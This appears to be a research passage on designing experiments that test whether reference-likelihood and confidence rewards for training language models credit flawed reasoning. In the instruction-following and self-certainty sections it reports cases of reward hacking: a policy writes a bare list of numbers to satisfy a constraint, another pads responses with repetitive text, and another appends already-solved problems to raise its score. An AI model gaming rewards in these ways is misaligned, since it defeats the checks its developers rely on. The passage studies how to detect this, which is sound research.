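| Error that changes the answer | x² − 5x = 0, so x(x + 5) = 0, so x is 0 or −5 | 0 | Yes |
| Error that keeps the answer | Dividing by x gives x = 5, the only solution | 5 | Yes |

The error that leaves the final answer unchanged matters most, because it produces a flawed positive, in which faulty reasoning ends in a correct answer. A reference-likelihood reward should fall after the other error simply because the chain now leads to 0, and a verifier would catch that wrong answer too.

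The rewording is a control, since almost any edit changes a likelihood a little. Gupta and Joshi cite a policy trained against a process reward model, which scores individual steps. When researchers rephrased the policy's responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. A good measure is therefore how often the error lowers the reward more than the rewording does. If the original scores 0.97, the reworded version 0.94 and the flawed version 0.96, the example counts against the reward, because the error lowered it by only 0.01 while the rewording lowered it by 0.03.

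If the two edits are equally large, a reward that doesn't depend on soundness would pass on about half of the solutions. With 200 solutions, a pass rate above 57% would be hard to attribute to chance. For errors that leave the answer unchanged, a pass rate well above half would be evidence for the reward, while a rate near half would be evidence against it, even if the reward detected every error that changed the answer.

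The main confounder is that the policy did not write the edited step, so the step may be improbable because of its style rather than its error. To avoid this, researchers can sample many continuations of the same correct opening from the policy and have experts pick one sound and one flawed continuation. Collections such as ProcessBench offer more natural errors, but other models wrote them, so style may still be a confounder.

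### Making subtle errors

The flawed versions could be made with a method that Han and colleagues developed to train TraceLift's quality model. They started from 3,000 school mathematics problems and 3,000 programming problems with reference reasoning. A language model then inserted one of seven types of error into the reasoning. For mathematics, these were arithmetic slips, wrong operations, dropped cases, confused units, unsupported jumps, stopping too early, and filler in place of reasoning.

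The mathematics prompt requires the model to place the error in one to four places, keep most of the wording, make later calculations agree with the error, and not hint that anything is wrong. These are good instructions for making subtle errors, but the prompt also requires a different final answer. To produce flawed positives, it would have to require the same answer and an invalid step. Experts would then need to check every edit, because many changes that leave the answer intact are harmless. Han and colleagues used a language model to rate their versions.

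Their programming prompt does not require a wrong result, so a plan that overlooks an unusual input could still lead to a program that passes its tests.

*EST-PRM* (2026) uses a similar prompt that changes exactly one step near the middle, but it too requires a wrong answer. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the final answer and changes an operator or number in one step. Such an edit can contradict the next line. If a chain states that 3 × 4 = 13 and then continues with 12, a model can notice the mismatch without understanding the problem. The experiment should therefore include errors that are consistent with the text after them.

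### When the chain states the answer

The closest existing experiment is in Garcia (2026). *The Last Word Often Wins* gave models finished solutions to GSM8K problems and asked for the answer. Each solution combined sound or corrupted steps with a right or wrong closing line, such as "The answer is 24". The table shows how often the models answered correctly, on 300 problems per column for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one.

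| Model | Sound steps, right line | Corrupted steps, right line | Sound steps, wrong line | Corrupted steps, wrong line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 100% | 95% | 40% | 2% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 100% | 98.7% | 35.3% | 4.7% |

The closing line mattered far more than the steps. When the models saw only the question, they answered just 6% and 1% correctly, so they could not have solved the problems themselves.

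This matters for a reference-likelihood reward because the scored text often contains the answer. *GeneralThinker*, for example, keeps everything before the box that holds the final answer. If the chain ends with "so the fraction is 1/4", the policy can copy 1/4 into the box regardless of the earlier reasoning.

Garcia measured only whether the most probable answer was right. An error could lower the reference answer's probability from 0.99 to 0.6 without changing that result, and GRPO would respond to the difference. So the high accuracy after corrupted steps suggests, but doesn't establish, that the reward would stay high.

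Experiments that insert errors should use reasoning chains both with and without a stated answer. Chains that state the answer test the reward as developers use it, and removing the answer shows whether the steps affect the score. The removal needs care, because when Garcia replaced the closing line with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation.", the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 gave answers with the wrong sign on 94 of 100 problems.

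Larger models may depend less on the closing line. When sound steps were followed by a wrong closing line, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters answered none of 200 problems correctly, while the 32-billion-parameter version answered 94 of 100 correctly. The wrong line was worded more strongly in the smaller model's test, so model size may not explain the whole difference.

### Removing the question or cutting the steps

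Besides inserting errors into a solution, experimenters can also leave it as it is and change what the scorer sees around it. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, using reward models trained to predict whether a solution is correct. They removed the question, paired the solution with a different question, or cut the first or second half of the steps. For each version, they used the reward model to select the best of several solutions and checked the final answers. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

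| What the reward model saw | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion, best of 16 | Llama 3.2, 1 billion, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 35.2% |
| No question | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| First half of the steps missing | 65.5% | 32.2% |
| Second half of the steps missing | 64.6% | 32.6% |
| A different question | 65.4% | 24.0% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the reward models score whether a solution is consistent rather than whether it solves the problem. The Qwen figures support this only weakly, since selection added just 2.1 points even with the full input. For Llama, removing the question reduced the gain from 10.4 points to 7.4, so the question mattered somewhat. A solution also repeats much of its question, so a reward model can score it without the question. Replacing the question with a different one eliminated Llama's whole gain, so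 the reward model's scores clearly depended on the question when it was there.

Another probe replaced the numbers in the question with random ones. This would work especially well for likelihoods. Suppose the policy gives "1/4" a probability of 0.97 after a sound simplification of 16/64. The software then changes the question to 16/62, keeps the chain and recomputes the probability. Style cannot explain a fall in the probability, because the chain is the same. If the probability stays near 0.97, the policy is copying the chain's conclusion without comparing it with the question. A reward based on that probability would also miss the errors in the iGSM solutions, where a step used the wrong quantity and then calculated correctly.

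Cutting the chain off after each step can show which steps raise the reward. At each cut, the software records the probability of the reference answer, much as Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues record that of the policy's own answer to measure causal importance. In the chain that cancels the sixes, the probability might jump from 0.02 to 0.98 at the invalid step. If flawed steps produce jumps as large as sound steps do, they receive the same credit.

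A policy rarely has to answer halfway through a solution, so a low probability for the answer there may only reflect the unusual format. Comparing a sound and a flawed version of the solution, both cut at the same point, largely removes this problem. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) makes such flawed versions at up to five positions per problem by corrupting a step and deleting everything after it, which also prevents later text from repairing the error.

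To test a confidence reward, researchers can delete the first half of a response and recompute the token probabilities in the second half. If the probabilities barely change, the policy's confidence in its conclusion depends little on the argument for it.

### Choosing the most likely of many responses

Best-of-n sampling imitates the optimization pressure of training without changing the policy. The software samples n responses to a question from the policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. Experts then grade that response without knowing n or how the software chose it.

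Increasing n is important because small groups can miss a rare flaw. Suppose 1% of responses contain a flaw that always gets the highest reward. The chance that the selected response has it grows quickly:

| Responses sampled | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of selecting the flaw | 1% | 4% | 15% | 47% | 92% |

The experiment compares the share of flawed positives among selected responses with correct answers to the share among randomly chosen correct responses to the same questions. Accuracy alone would be misleading. Selecting by the probability of the reference answer will nearly always find a reasoning chain that leads to that answer, so accuracy could approach 100% while the reasoning gets worse.

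Length is the main confounder because some confidence rewards favour short responses, which have fewer steps that could go wrong. Experts should therefore also grade randomly chosen correct responses of similar length.

A flawed share that falls as n grows would support the reward, while a rising share would count against it, most clearly if accuracy also rises. Even a falling share would not guarantee success in training, because selection can only find flaws that the starting policy already produces at a noticeable rate, and training can make much rarer flaws common.

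### Training from the same starting point

The most direct test would be to train copies of one model with different rewards: a reference-likelihood reward, a confidence reward, a verifier, a mixture of verifier and likelihood, and a random reward as a control. Every copy would get the same questions, the same number of sampled responses, and the same tuning effort. Experts would grade responses from several checkpoints, because accuracy under confidence rewards often rises before it falls. They would mark the first invalid step in a response without knowing which reward the model was trained with.

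The most informative result is the share of flawed positives among correct answers. The main confounder is that the trained models will answer different questions correctly. Suppose that, whatever the reward, 10% of correct answers to easy questions and 40% of correct answers to hard questions are flawed positives. A model that answers 180 easy questions and 20 hard ones correctly has 26 flawed positives among 200 correct answers, or 13%. A better model that answers 180 easy questions and 120 hard ones correctly has 66 among 300, or 22%. Its reasoning looks worse only because it solved more hard questions. Researchers can avoid this by calculating the share at each difficulty level and weighting the levels the same way for every model.

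If the share is clearly higher with the likelihood reward than with the verifier at similar accuracy, the likelihood itself is causing harm. If neither share falls during training, the problem is more general and probably affects any reward based on the final answer. A likelihood reward would pass if its share fell, or at least stayed no higher than the verifier's.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran part of this comparison. They compared a verifier's reward with several reference-likelihood rewards, but judged success by answers and perplexity. Experts could grade the chains of thought from models trained in this way. The full test would also need to include the confidence, mixed and random rewards.

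### A likelihood bonus for following instructions

The nearest published training comparison is in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026). Its tasks combine a request with constraints that a program can check, such as using exactly five numbers. The verifier does not check whether the response answers the request. In one example, DeepSeek V4 Pro satisfied the five-number constraint by writing only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,".

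Training with the verifier alone lowered the quality of responses, so the researchers tried adding a likelihood bonus:

reward = verifier score + 0.1 × e^(average log-probability per token)

A frozen copy of the starting model computes the log-probability of the response given the request with its constraints removed. The bonus applies only if the response satisfies at least one constraint.

They also tested a calibrated bonus with two limits. Before training, the starting model writes one response to the request with the constraints and one without, and the software computes the average log-probability of each. A new response gets a bonus of 0.1 if its own average lies between these two values and it satisfies a constraint. Below the lower limit, it gets only the verifier score. Above the upper limit, it gets nothing. The results for Qwen3-1.7B were:

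| Training | Constraints satisfied | Quality, 1 to 10 | Log-probability per token | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Verifier only | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Verifier and direct bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| Verifier and calibrated bonus | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

With the verifier alone, responses became short and improbable. With the direct bonus, they became more probable than before training, but they were also long, repetitive and the lowest in quality of all. Only 18% of their two-token sequences were unique, down from 71% before training. The relationship between likelihood and quality thus reversed at high likelihoods, much as in the GPT-2 experiment on the likelihood trap.

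The bonus was surprisingly small to have had this effect. An average log-probability of −1.50 gives a bonus of about 0.02, and −0.68 gives about 0.05, while the verifier score can reach 1. GRPO may explain the effect, because when all eight responses in a group satisfy the constraints, their rewards differ only in the bonus, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges that difference.

The calibrated bonus preserved quality, so likelihood was useful within a limited range. Quality fell to 3.51 without the range's upper limit and to 2.16 without its lower limit. The calibrated bonus also worked on average across five setups with models of up to 8 billion parameters, though Yoon and colleagues report the direct bonus only for Qwen3-1.7B.

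GPT-5.6 Sol, rather than people, rated the quality of the responses. A bias towards predictable text cannot explain the main result, since the judge gave the most predictable responses the lowest scores. The larger limitation is the task, because the ratings cover whether a response is helpful, relevant and accurate, but do not assess individual reasoning steps. Also, no model was trained on likelihood alone.

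### How many responses to grade

Expert grading is expensive, so the size of the training test matters. Suppose that 20% of correct responses are flawed under one reward and 30% under another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

correct responses. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The terms 0.2 × 0.8 and 0.3 × 0.7 measure how much individual responses vary. If half of all answers are correct, this takes about 580 questions with one response each. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would take about 1,090 correct responses per group.

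The calculation assumes independent responses, and repeated answers to one question are not independent. A policy that divides by x in one answer to x² = 5x will probably do so in the next, so grading the second adds little information. With m responses per question, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is 0 if responses to the same question are no more alike than others and 1 if they always share the same verdict. Gupta and Joshi report a value of 0.53 for verifier mistakes across eight responses to a question, though shared difficulty may account for part of this. The value for reasoning errors is unknown, but 0.53 gives an idea of the cost:

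| Correct responses graded per question | Responses needed per group | Questions needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 | 290 |
| 2 | 444 | 222 |
| 4 | 751 | 188 |
| 8 | 1,366 | 171 |

Grading one response per question is therefore the most economical choice unless questions are scarce.

Results also vary between training runs. If the results of repeated runs with the same reward have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 5.7 points. A 10-point gap could then be partly luck, however many responses the experts grade, so each reward needs several runs.

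### When graders disagree

One way to handle disagreement between annotators is to discard the disputed cases. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, had three people annotate each of 350 creative writing examples and removed those they disagreed on, leaving 207. This makes sense for a benchmark of clear cases, but in a study of subtle reasoning errors it would probably remove many of the errors that matter most.

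It is better to have two experts grade each response independently, naming the first invalid step and explaining why it is invalid. If they disagree, each reads the other's objection and may change the verdict, and a third expert decides any remaining disagreements. The researchers can then calculate the result twice, counting any still-doubtful responses first as sound and then as flawed. If the conclusion changes, the study hasn't settled the question.

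Two graders can agree on a verdict for different reasons. Both might reject a proof, one because of a real gap and the other because of unusual notation. Wang and colleagues measured a similar difference in language models used as judges. They split people's reasons into separate points and counted how many each model also gave. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the preferred response about equally often, but o3-mini's match with the human reasons was almost 50% lower. A grading study should therefore report agreement on the verdict and on the faulty step separately.

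Two graders can agree and still both miss an error. If graders find 80% of flawed responses and wrongly reject 5% of sound ones, true flawed shares of 20% and 30% would be measured as 20% and 27.5%. Detecting this smaller difference raises the required sample from 290 to about 500 per group. Including solutions with deliberately inserted errors in the grading would show how many errors the graders miss.

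### Replacing the scorer

A reward based on the policy's own likelihoods may be high for a flawed chain of reasoning because likelihood is a poor measure of soundness in any model, or because the policy is prone to the same mistake. Computing the reward with another model, such as a frozen copy of the starting policy or a model of similar ability from a different family, can help separate these explanations.

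Researchers can first rescore the responses that experts have already graded, which requires no new training. For each scorer, they can measure how often it ranks a sound response above a flawed positive for the same question. If the policy does this 45% of the time and the other model 75%, self-scoring is the main problem. If both are near 50%, changing the scorer will not help much. The researchers can then train with each scorer and compare the shares of flawed positives.

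The main confounder is the scorer's ability. A much stronger scorer may give the reference answer a probability of 0.97 from the question alone, so no chain can raise it much. Researchers should therefore report each scorer's result without a chain, and they should compare rankings rather than raw likelihoods because models divide text into different tokens. Poor results from both models would not prove that likelihood is at fault, since models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes.

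*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) ran part of this test with self-certainty as the reward. A frozen copy of the base model scored one policy, while another policy scored itself with its current parameters. After about 100 updates, the first policy learned to append an extra problem it had already solved to its responses. This raised its self-certainty score, but responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. The policy that scored itself remained stable.

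Freezing the scorer therefore made the reward easier to exploit. Yoon and colleagues' direct bonus also came from a frozen model, and their policy exploited it through repetition. It is less clear why self-scoring protected the other policy, since adding predictable text should raise its per-token average too.

That protection doesn't hold in every setting. When Jin and colleagues trained with self-certainty on programming problems, performance declined to a similar level at all three sampling temperatures they tested. Changing the number of responses sampled per question between 8, 12 and 16 also made little difference. The two studies used different models and tasks, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

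*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* suggests updating the scorer periodically as a compromise. Replacing the frozen copy every 50 updates, for example, would test whether the policy learns to exploit the scorer only when the scorer stays fixed for longer. Using a scorer from another model family would add the missing comparison, if experts grade the reasoning as well as the answers.
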